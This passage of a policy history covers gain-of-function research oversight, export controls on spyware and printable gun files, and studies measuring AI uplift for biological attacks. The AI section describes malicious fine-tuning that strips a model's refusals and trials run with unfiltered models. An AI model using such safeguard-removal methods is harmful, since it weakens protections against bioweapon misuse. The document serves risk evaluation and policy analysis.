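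Gryphon found that most gain-of-function experiments would add little or no risk, but a few could add a great deal, for example by making a coronavirus more transmissible. Some experiments had practical benefits, particularly for making flu vaccines, while the benefits of others depended on future advances. In May 2016 NSABB, the advisory board that had handled the H5N1 papers, used Gryphon's assessment to conclude that only a small subset of the experiments needed extra oversight.

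Readers could still get absolute numbers from Gryphon's report. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses it to put the yearly chance that an accident in this kind of American research causes a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. The paper doubles that figure because Gryphon had judged deliberate misuse about as serious as accidents, then multiplies it by four, assuming that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States, to get a worldwide risk of 0.016% to 0.8% a year. Both multipliers are rough guesses, but the result is broadly in line with Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates for 14 laboratories (0.14% to 1.4% a year) and very far from Fouchier's.

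Simon Wain-Hobson, a French virologist who has long opposed these experiments, complained in *The Fauci factor* (2026) that the government commissioned the report only after the controversy had erupted, and that nobody ever weighed the risks against what he considered imaginary benefits. He is right about the timing. The lack of weighing was partly deliberate, since the NIH had left that job to the advisory board, but the board didn't produce a common scale either. It had ratios for the risks but only descriptions of the benefits, so the two couldn't be combined arithmetically.

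### Case-by-case review in private

In December 2017 the NIH lifted the pause, and its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), adopted a framework called P3CO, short for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported that proposals to make viruses more dangerous would go through an extra review before the NIH decided whether to fund them.

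The framework followed the advisory board in covering only a small subset of research. It applied if an experiment was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced version of a pathogen that was likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. A committee at HHS then asked, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question, but the framework did not require anyone to estimate the probability of a pandemic. The two questions are close to the conditions that Lipsitch and Galvani had taken from the Nuremberg Code.

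Critics could not tell how the committee applied these tests because HHS did not name the reviewers or publish their reasoning. Lipsitch and Inglesby protested in 2019 after it emerged that the department had quietly approved new bird flu experiments by Fouchier's and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's groups. The committee also saw only the proposals the funding agency sent it, a handful in the first five years. The framework exempted surveillance and vaccine development and did not cover privately funded work. In 2023 Congress's auditors pointed out that HHS had never explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant.

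The best-known dispute over that phrase concerned experiments in Wuhan that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. The NIH had funded them through an American non-profit. Agency staff decided that P3CO did not apply because nobody had shown that these viruses could infect people. In one experiment, an altered virus made mice sicker than the original did. The viruses were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source, but the case showed how much the decision to apply P3CO depended on what an official anticipated.

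### What COVID-19 changed

Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from an infected animal or from a laboratory in Wuhan, and most of the American agencies that have taken a position hold it with low confidence. If a laboratory caused the pandemic, there has been one such disaster in a few decades of this kind of work, which would put the risk near or above the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. We would learn much less from a natural origin, because one pandemic that began outside a laboratory is almost no evidence of how often laboratories will cause them.

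Officials issued the next policy in May 2024, while the origin of the virus was still disputed. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributed the policy to the pandemic and to concern about the American-funded studies in Wuhan. The origin dispute gave officials a reason to act but did not change any of the numerical estimates. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that questions about the virus's origin had sharpened an older argument between researchers who thought the government had been too lax about laboratory safety and others who warned that stricter rules would stifle useful research without making anyone safer.

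The 2024 policy merged P3CO with the rules for dual-use research. It replaced a short list of pathogens with broad categories, added threats to crops and livestock, and gave more detail about which experiments needed review. It was narrower than a 2023 proposal, but COGR, an association of research universities, complained that it "vastly expands" the number of agents and experiments needing review and places heavy new burdens on institutions.

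The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5 President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to replace it within 120 days and suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. In the order, he criticized weak oversight at home and American funding of research in China, but gave no estimate of risk. The timing was partly due to the argument over COVID-19, since in April the White House had published a web page declaring a laboratory leak the pandemic's true origin, a much firmer conclusion than the agencies had reached.

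NIH's *Implementation Update* withdrew the agency's instructions for the 2024 policy and refused new applications for such research. In June, the agency said it would terminate funding for projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight and suspend the rest, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine. Several experts thought the order was worded so broadly that it could stop fairly safe studies with large benefits. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported.

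### The 2026 prohibition

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated July 20, 2026, and came about ten months late. It lists seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, changing which species it infects or recreating an extinct one. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Wain-Hobson welcomed the policy and noted that most of the list had appeared in the 2004 Fink report, which had recommended only that such work be reviewed.

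Agencies may not fund research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the outcomes if it could also have serious consequences for society. If research "could potentially" produce such an outcome, they may fund it after a new review body has checked that it is not prohibited. Funding can therefore depend on whether a risk is "substantial", which the policy doesn't define. It does define research as having "the potential" for an outcome when experts expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes experiments where it is technically possible but highly unlikely. That definition comes almost unchanged from the 2024 policy, where it explained "reasonably anticipated".

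Likelihood here means the chance that the experiment will produce a more dangerous organism. Lipsitch, Inglesby and Fouchier had argued about the chance that a worker would then catch it and take it home. Under the new policy, a laboratory cannot get permission for prohibited work by being very safe, so Fouchier's safeguards, the source of nearly all the disagreement, no longer affect whether the work is allowed. This makes the rule easier to apply, but the rule also treats a virus in the world's best laboratory the same as one in a mediocre laboratory, even though the risk could differ a hundredfold.

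The policy is unclear about benefits. A footnote says officials should weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, but the opening section says that the benefits of some research do not outweigh its risks and that nobody should do it "in any circumstance".

Researchers now carry most of the burden of proof. Before applying for money, they must state in writing whether their work falls into either category, and their institution must certify the answer. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. A deliberately false one can lead to the loss of federal life-science funding for up to five years. Flagging a harmless project mainly causes delay, and the target for the review itself is 90 days, so anyone in doubt has good reason to flag the project or propose a different one. The policy answers the old complaint about secrecy, at least on paper, because the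 review body must name its members and publish a yearly report on its recommendations.

Purely computational research is exempt, even if researchers use it to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies once someone proposes to make the agent. Privately funded research is also largely unrestricted, because a ban would need new legislation. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* assumes that a quarter of the world's work on potential pandemic viruses takes place in the United States. If so, even a complete American ban would remove only about a quarter of the accident risk, unless other countries did the same.

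In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. Infectious-disease experts said in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that it could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch, who had wanted tighter controls for more than a decade, as saying the ways the policy could be carried out "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

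Agencies had until October 18 to set up the review body. The policy gives two deadlines for the agencies' guidance, mid-November 2026 and January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says projects already flagged will stay paused until the agency has set its own requirements. By early December there was no clear sign that either the review body or the guidance existed, so the 2025 suspension was probably still in force.

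A less prominent proposal might do more to settle the argument over numbers. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a biosafety policy that would cover natural pathogens as well as genetically altered ones. According to NIH's (2026) summary, institutions with NIH funding would have to report every confirmed or potential laboratory infection, and every incident at the two highest biosafety levels. Lipsitch and Inglesby had four infections to work with. More complete reports would give a better count, but calculating a rate also requires knowing how many hours people spent working with each pathogen, and the summary does not mention collecting that.

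## Intrusion software and printable gun files, 2013–2022

By 2013, most encryption software had been free of American export limits for more than a decade. That year, governments tried to control spyware that companies sold to foreign police and intelligence services, and designs for 3D-printed guns. The evidence of harm was much stronger for spyware, but the first American attempt to control it failed within a year.

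### Spyware traced to its sellers

When several Arab governments fell in 2011, their archives showed that North American and European companies had been selling them surveillance technology. Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto, then began tracing individual attacks to the products used in them.

The best-known early case came from Bahrain. In the spring of 2012, pro-democracy activists received emails with attachments that looked like photographs or documents but were really programs. Bloomberg News obtained the emails, and Citizen Lab's *From Bahrain With Love* (2012) describes how researchers deliberately infected a simulated computer to see what would happen. The program collected passwords, screenshots, keystrokes and Skype calls, and connected to an internet address belonging to Bahrain's main telephone company. Its memory contained the text "finspyv4.01", and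 it disguised its code in the same unusual way as another program, which contacted a web address registered to Gamma International, the maker of the spyware FinSpy.

The researchers wrote that they "suspect" the program was FinSpy. Even if it was, the evidence did not show who the customer was, and a Gamma executive told Bloomberg that someone might have stolen a demonstration copy. Two years later a hacker released what appeared to be the company's internal files. The Intercept's *Leaked Files German Spy Company Helped Bahrain Track Arab Spring Protesters* (2014) reported that they included messages in which Bahraini operators complained to customer service that they were "losing targets daily". Citizen Lab had very probably been right, but governments had to act before they had this evidence.

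Citizen Lab's *For Their Eyes Only* (2013) reported finding servers for the same family of spyware in 36 countries. These included Ethiopia and Turkmenistan but also Canada and Germany, and a server's location does not show who operates it. The individual cases were stronger evidence than the server locations. They showed that the software worked and that somebody was using it against dissidents, but not how common this was or whether a government that was refused a licence would simply buy from a supplier elsewhere.

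Britain and France, whose companies had attracted much of the criticism, each proposed a control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting countries that agrees on common lists of arms and dual-use goods. The group had adopted the 64-bit encryption limit in 1998, and in December 2013 its 41 members accepted both proposals. The French one covered systems for monitoring internet traffic, and the British one covered "intrusion software". Privacy International's *International Agreement Reached Controlling Export Of Mass And Intrusive Surveillance Technology* noted that this term echoes the spyware industry's marketing. Members cannot veto each other's exports, and each has to write the agreed controls into its own law.

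### A definition that fitted defenders too

To meet the definition of intrusion software, software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection or to defeat a computer's protections. It must also extract or change data, or alter how a program normally runs so that the computer follows instructions from outside.

That describes FinSpy, but also most serious *exploits*, pieces of code that use a flaw in a program to take control of it. Security researchers write exploits to prove that a flaw is real and check that a repair works. Companies hire *penetration testers* to break into their networks before criminals do, and the testers use tools that create and deliver exploits.

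The Wassenaar members controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology required to develop it, but not the software itself. In export law, "technology" includes knowledge, so a researcher who privately explained to a foreign software company how to take over its product might be exporting a controlled item.

The United States usually puts Wassenaar changes into effect in about six months, but it took until May 2015 to publish even a proposal for the 2013 changes, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). BIS said the control would cover penetration-testing products and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities" of computers. Exporters would need a licence for every country except Canada. BIS would by default refuse a licence for anything able to use a *zero-day*, a flaw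 still unknown to the software's maker.

Any new flaw a researcher reports is by definition a zero-day. Under the deemed-export rule, a company with security staff from several countries might also have needed licences for conversations in its own office. A researcher could have published a flaw without a licence but might have needed one to warn the foreign company that could fix it.

BIS wrote that the rule's impact was "unknown to BIS" and asked companies four questions: how many more licence applications they would have to file, how many of those would be for deemed exports, whether the rule would harm legitimate security work, and how long the paperwork would take. None of the questions was about how much spyware the rule would keep from repressive governments.

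### Almost 300 comments

BIS received almost 300 comments, which it later said raised three main objections: the entries covered far more than anyone intended, the licensing burden on legitimate business was heavy and unnecessary, and the control on technology could cripple security research. Companies including Google, Cisco and Symantec opposed the proposal. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, wrote that the rule would directly affect his work and that BIS's clarifications left it as broad and ambiguous as before.

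Few critics denied the abuses that had prompted the control. Ten trade organisations called Wassenaar's goals "constructive" in a letter published by the National Foreign Trade Council. The Electronic Frontier Foundation filed a joint comment with groups that knew the human rights problem well. It argued that BIS had gone much further than Wassenaar required, since Britain's version of the control did not try to cover exploits themselves. Even Privacy International, which had campaigned against the spyware trade, conceded in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* that the proposal lacked strong and clear protections for research.

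Commerce officials replied that they did not intend to restrict research, but researchers had little reason to rely on that. Tim Maurer, who worked on cybersecurity policy at the Carnegie Endowment, pointed out in its *Internet Freedom and Export Controls* (2016) that federal prosecutors had already stretched the wording of an anti-hacking law to seek harsh sentences.

Most of the evidence about the control's burden consisted of predictions from people who would bear it, but they were describing their daily work, which they knew far better than BIS did. At least one burden was also observable in Japan, which had already adopted the control. In September 2015, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the difficulty of complying.

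Meanwhile, the evidence of risk was getting stronger. On July 5, 2015, two weeks before the comment deadline, someone broke into Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, and published about 400 gigabytes of its data. The files showed dealings with security agencies in more than 20 countries, including Sudan. This strengthened the case for BIS's proposal, but evidence of risk does not seem to have driven the decision. In March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker announced that the United States would ask Wassenaar to remove the control on technology for developing intrusion software altogether.

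In the break-even rule, *p* and *H* had if anything risen, but the lost benefit, *B*, was much larger than officials had assumed. Part of that benefit was security, because a rule that slowed the repair of software flaws would have left more people exposed to spyware. The Hacking Team leak also raised doubts about how much of the harm the control would prevent (*m*). Italy had adopted the same control and then given the company a blanket licence to export worldwide, which it did not revoke until 2016.

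### The narrower rule

The United States did not get everything it asked for, because most of the other members had already written the control into law. The changes Wassenaar published in December 2017 kept the control on technology but exempted information shared to report a flaw or respond to an attack. They also limited the control on tools more closely to those used for "command and control" of intrusion software, and exempted products that only deliver basic updates.

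BIS issued an interim rule almost four years later, in October 2021. A new licence exception lets companies send the controlled items to most destinations without applying for a licence. They generally still need one to supply government users in many countries and some private buyers in places such as China. They may not use the exception if they have reason to know that the buyer will break into computers without the owner's permission. The 2015 proposal had depended mostly on what the software could do, while the new rule depended much more on who would get it and why, which an estimate of uplift also needs to specify.

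BIS now estimated the cost at $2,520 a year, based on 170 extra licence applications that would each take about half an hour at $30 an hour. This counts the time spent filling in the form but not the time a lawyer spends working out whether the company needs to apply. BIS received only 12 comments, one of which called the figure a gross underestimate. In the final rule, which took effect in May 2022, BIS kept its estimate because nobody had supplied data to support a different one. The 2015 objections had been enough to stop a rule, although BIS's summary of them contains no figures either.

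It is hard to say whether the control has protected many dissidents. German prosecutors have used the European version, charging four former managers of the FinFisher companies, which made FinSpy, in 2023 with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. The United States also used a more direct method in November 2021, when BIS put the Israeli spyware company NSO Group on the Entity List. That required evidence about one company's conduct but no definition of intrusion software.

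### The plastic pistol

Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, founded Defense Distributed to put gun designs online. In May 2013 the group posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of printed plastic, and people downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. On May 8 the State Department wrote that the group might have exported technical data covered by the arms rules. It told Wilson to treat ten sets of files as controlled until officials decided whether they were.

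The letter did not explain what harm the files might do. It put the burden on the publisher, Wilson, who had to take the files down and then wait nearly two years for an answer. He complied, but other people had already copied the files to The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site outside American control.

The Liberator was a poor weapon. When the federal firearms bureau tested copies, one fired eight shots and another, printed in a different plastic, shattered on the first. It offered nothing to someone who could buy a gun at an American shop, but it was more useful to people who could not pass a background check, wanted to get past a metal detector, or lived in a country with strict gun laws. The export rules could directly address only the last group, because they did not stop Wilson from giving the files to Americans by other means.

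### Harm that would last forever

Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing among other things that the department was imposing a prior restraint on speech. A district judge refused to suspend the restriction while the case continued, and in September 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, upheld that decision 2–1.

The majority compared the harm from each possible mistake, much as Judge Warren had done in the hydrogen bomb case, and did not decide whether the restriction was constitutional. If the court wrongly kept the restriction, Defense Distributed would temporarily lose its rights. If it wrongly lifted the restriction, the group could post as many new files as it liked, and they would stay online forever even if the government eventually won. The majority accepted the State Department's view that this would damage national security and did not require an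 estimate of the damage.

Warren was weighing the delay of a magazine article against thermonuclear war. The harm from a plastic pistol, *H*, is much smaller, and being permanent does not make it large. Judge Edith Jones dissented. She regarded the restriction as a prior restraint on lawful, unclassified information and thought the majority should have addressed the constitutional question.

The Liberator files had been circulating for three years by then, so the fact that an online release can't be undone was a weak reason to keep restricting them. It was a stronger reason to restrict the group's new designs, which included files for making the main part of an AR-15 rifle.

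### A reversal without an explanation

The government had won at every stage of the case, but in June 2018 it settled. It agreed to let Defense Distributed publish, to take the files off the munitions list temporarily while it prepared a permanent change, and to pay nearly $40,000 of the group's costs. Officials were already planning to move most ordinary guns from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's, arguing that shops sold them widely and that they gave no critical military advantage. That argument is reasonable for ordinary guns, but it does not address plastic guns that a metal detector might miss, which the State Department had described to the Texas courts as a particular danger.

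Several states, led by Washington, sued at once. Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle blocked the change on July 31, four days after Defense Distributed had put its files back online. The group replied that the files were available elsewhere. Lasnik answered in August that posting a file on a well-known site was not harmless just because a determined searcher might find it in a remote corner of the internet. He was right that convenience mattered, as it had for encryption, but nobody had measured how many more people would get the files from a well-known site.

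In November 2019 Judge Lasnik set aside the government's change of policy. He found that the State Department had not given Congress the required notice and had reversed its position without a reasoned explanation. For years the department had claimed that printable gun files threatened national security and foreign policy, and it had neither produced evidence that the threat had gone nor explained why it no longer mattered. The main evidence against the government was its own earlier statements, and the states did not have to prove that printed guns would kill people.

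In January 2020 the government completed the permanent transfer of control over these guns and files to the Commerce Department. The states sued again and won a preliminary order, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court threw it out in April 2021 by two votes to one. The majority held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing both the State Department's decision to remove an item from the munitions list and the Commerce Department's new rule, and it did not weigh any evidence of harm. The states were challenging a relaxation of controls, but the same bar on review had prevented Phil Karn from challenging a restriction on his disk of encryption code in the 1990s.

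The states lost less than it seemed, because the Commerce Department had written its exception for gun files while they were suing. Under that exception, anyone who wants to post a machine-ready file for a gun's frame or receiver still needs a licence.

American rules could do little about designers in other countries. In March 2020 a group led by a German designer released the FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun intended for people who cannot buy regulated gun parts. Within about two years, rebels in Myanmar were making and carrying it.

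## Measuring what AI models add to an attacker's ability, 2023–2026

In the earlier disputes, nobody ran an experiment to measure how much a release would help an attacker. The boards that reviewed the bird flu papers, for example, asked experts what they thought would happen. Large language models are easier to test. Researchers can give one group a model and another only a web browser, set both the same task and compare the results. Since 2023 they have run several such trials, mostly about biological weapons, where the potential harm is largest.

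### From exam questions to real attacks

The cheapest test is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions that researchers put to the model. One benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, asks about practical problems in virus laboratories, and human experts average about 22% on it. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that Claude, the company's family of models, went from scoring below the experts to comfortably above them within a year. A low score is fairly good evidence that a model can't help much, provided the testers made a proper effort to get good answers out of it. A high score is weaker evidence of danger, because a novice may not know what to ask, as the examiner did, and may follow a wrong answer without noticing.

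In a planning exercise, two groups each write a plan for an attack, one with the model and one without, and specialists grade the plans. This tests whether people can get useful answers from the model, but not whether they can carry out the plan. In a laboratory trial, participants do the work themselves with harmless organisms, so the trial also tests skills that people usually learn by practice. It still does not test whether someone could buy the materials and avoid the police, or would want to kill people.

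*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on chosen examples. Testers can use it to imitate an attacker who has the weights, first removing the model's tendency to refuse and then teaching it more about the dangerous subject. This is close to essential for an open-weight model, because someone may alter the released model before misusing it. Testers must still measure the altered model, and if they use benchmarks, the result has the same weakness as any other benchmark score.

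Evidence of actual misuse has the closest link to real harm, but it is incomplete and comes only after release. Anthropic can monitor what people do with Claude on its own servers, but nobody can monitor an open-weight model on a private computer. A case of misuse also doesn't show what the criminal would have managed without the model, just as Denning and Baugh's encryption cases did not show how many investigations would otherwise have succeeded. Biological attacks are too rare for a count to be useful. If serious attempts happened once a decade, it would take many decades to notice that the rate had doubled.

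### Two inconclusive studies in early 2024

RAND, an American research organisation, published the first of two early planning studies in January 2024. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), teams of researchers played attackers planning a large biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly, and RAND said that existing models "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack".

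Differences between the teams could easily have hidden a modest effect of the model. The researchers wanted a more sensitive test, with more models, more participants and less irrelevant variation, according to *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*, a forum post that quotes the report. Some teams complained that the models refused to answer or gave vague answers, so the study partly measured the developers' safeguards, which someone with the weights could remove.

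OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a larger trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, on January 31, 2024. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Gryphon Scientific, which had assessed gain-of-function research for the NIH, wrote five tasks covering the stages of making and using a biological weapon. Participants had up to five hours to write their answers, and graders scored each answer out of 10 without knowing which group had written it.

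With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 points higher for students. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant. The gap between experts and students is hard to interpret because only the experts used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. The students may have gained less because they knew less biology, or because their version refused to answer.

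A result is *statistically significant* if it would rarely arise by chance when the model makes no difference, usually less than one time in 20. Each comparison in OpenAI's trial had about 25 people in each group. With groups that small, a trial has a good chance of producing a significant result only if the average person with the model outscores nearly four-fifths of the people without it. OpenAI wrote that its trial could detect "only very large effect sizes". A newsletter item, *Study finds GPT-4 no more risky than online search in aiding bioweapon development*, nevertheless reported that GPT-4 posed negligible additional risk.

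OpenAI interpreted its own results differently. It thought GPT-4 might help experts find information, and it warned against relying on statistical significance alone. The warning was reasonable because a significance test puts the burden of proof on whoever claims uplift, and the one-in-20 rule sets a high standard of proof. That convention makes sense when a company claims that its new drug works, but a regulator worried about a catastrophe would usually want to know the largest uplift still consistent with the results. That figure may be high even when a small trial finds no significant uplift.

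OpenAI also acknowledged that it did not know how large an uplift would matter. An extra 0.88 points for a biologist might mean a slightly clearer answer or the one missing step. The company also counted the people who scored at least 8 out of 10. For almost every task, more people reached that score with GPT-4, but the differences were again not statistically significant. NTIA had both studies available when it wrote its 2024 report on model weights.

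### Safeguards for a risk nobody could rule out

By May 2025, Anthropic had set thresholds for uplift before testing for it. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, the technical report published with the model, Anthropic said that a fivefold uplift would create significant additional risk and that an uplift of 2.8-fold or less would keep the risk acceptable. To measure uplift, it gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

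The control group averaged 25%, people with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people with Claude Opus 4, the stronger model, averaged 63%. Dividing by the control group's score gives an uplift of 1.7 for Sonnet and 2.53 for Opus. Every participant still made at least one critical error.

The Opus result was below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable, but not by enough to be reassuring with so few people. Anthropic gave a margin of 13 percentage points either way for both the control group and the Opus group. If that describes the spread among individuals, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from less than 2 to more than 3.5. The fivefold threshold was also one that nobody could have reached in this trial, since a perfect score of 100% would have been only four times the control group's average. (Anthropic had an alternative threshold for "raw uplift" of 0.8.)

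The other tests gave conflicting results. Opus scored above the level Anthropic had set as a sign of danger on one long virology task, and in a middle zone on another. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Deloitte's specialists thought it substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but it kept making mistakes that would have stopped many attackers. Anthropic no longer found the Virology Capabilities Test useful for this decision, because even an older Claude model had beaten the human experts.

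Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's voluntary policy requires stronger protections if a model reaches a danger threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below one. Anthropic added the protections to Opus 4 without having determined whether the model needed them. They included programs that monitor conversations and block a narrow class of questions and answers about weapons, as well as tighter security against theft of the weights. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky, only that it was close enough that "we can't rule it out".

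Anthropic had put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe, whereas a significance test puts it on showing an added risk. Ho and Berg reasonably asked, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, how the company got from such mixed results to its decision. But the decision didn't need strong evidence, because the safeguards affected few legitimate users and Anthropic could remove them later if further tests were reassuring. A developer that hosts its model can respond to a doubtful result by releasing the model with a filter. The same result would have forced the developer of an open-weight model to either release it or withhold it, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave the filter out.

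### Making an open model as dangerous as possible

OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this "malicious fine-tuning". For biology, the researchers trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For computer attacks, they trained it to solve hacking puzzles while writing and running its own code. They did not release the resulting models.

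OpenAI tested whether an attacker could alter gpt-oss to reach "High" capability, the level at which the company's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. The altered model did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was itself below High. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that the altered model did not reach High in either field. The result is more convincing because few attackers have training tools as good as OpenAI's.

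To assess marginal risk, OpenAI also ran its biology tests on other open-weight models. On most tests, at least one existing model scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly as well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available in open models but would not advance them substantially. This is consistent with an outside index of general ability, which the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. On that index, gpt-oss scored about 141, and an open model that the Chinese company Alibaba had released two weeks earlier scored about 146.

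These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. The company had tested the model before taking an irreversible step, as the earlier worked example recommended. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and nobody measured what people could do with the altered model. The comparison with o3 also understated the risk of gpt-oss, because OpenAI could monitor o3's users and cut them off. The same weights will still be available in a few years, when attackers will have better training methods. Comparing gpt-oss with other open models also did not prevent small increases from adding up over many releases.

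### What 153 novices managed in a laboratory

Trials with people remained rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed only Anthropic's planning exercise in a table covering seven leading developers. OpenAI's GPT-4 trial was by then 18 months old. Laboratory evidence was even scarcer. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures. It found no sign of uplift, but the people without Claude also did surprisingly well, so there was little room for the model to help.

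The largest and so far most informative laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June 26 to August 22, 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone got four hours of training in using language models. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, and the people who judged their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

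The participants had five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus they made was harmless. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Five of the 76 people with only the internet succeeded (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with AI models (5.2%). Nine successes are too few to show whether the models helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet-only group's ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

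A short calculation shows how large an effect the trial could reliably have found. Let *a* be the success rate without the models, *b* the rate with them, and *n* the number of people in each group. By the usual convention, a trial can reliably detect a rise from *a* to *b* only if

*b* − *a* ≥ 2.8 × √([*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] ÷ *n*)

The square root is the typical error in the measured difference. The multiplier of 2.8 limits false alarms to one in 20 and gives a four-in-five chance of detecting a true effect. With *a* at 6.6% and *n* at 77, the two sides are equal when *b* is about 22%. The models would have had to more than triple the success rate, from 5 people to about 17, for the researchers to detect the effect reliably. Hong and colleagues used a slightly more lenient test and calculated that they had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success, but only a 36%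 chance of detecting a doubling. Detecting a 1.4-fold rise from such a low baseline would take about 1,600 people in each group.

The trial was so weak because the work was harder than expected. When the researchers planned it, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The researchers and the forecasters all overestimated the novices and expected the models to more than double the success rate. This is a reason to be wary of filling gaps in a risk estimate with expert judgement, as the quantitative methods described earlier do.

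To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI assistance multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence.) The estimated probability that the true effect was positive was about 86%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, which calls for some caution, but other versions of the model gave similar answers. There was no sign that the gains compounded across tasks. The estimate for the whole central sequence was 1.32, whereas a 1.4-fold gain on each of three independent tasks could compound to nearly threefold.

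The detailed results are more consistent with a modest benefit than with none. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Assembling DNA went worse because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People who used the models more did not do better, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the AI group's opinion of the models fell, while the other group became more convinced that not having them was a disadvantage.

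This trial gives regulators an upper limit on uplift, which the 2024 studies did not. For a typical task, an uplift much above 2.6-fold is unlikely, and Anthropic's threat analysis had treated anything up to 2.8-fold as acceptable. That limit applies only to novices using mid-2025 models with free access to a well-equipped laboratory. A trained biologist might get more from the same models because she would spot the wrong sequences. The ratio also covers only people who try. Sustained help from a model could tempt amateurs who would otherwise not bother, even if it barely improved each one's chances. Bethe similarly feared that an easy method would tempt governments.

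The comparison group is also a problem for decisions about releasing model weights, because its members had no AI at all, while by 2026 anyone denied access to a new model could download an older one. To measure the marginal risk of a release, a trial would need a third group using the best open-weight model already available.

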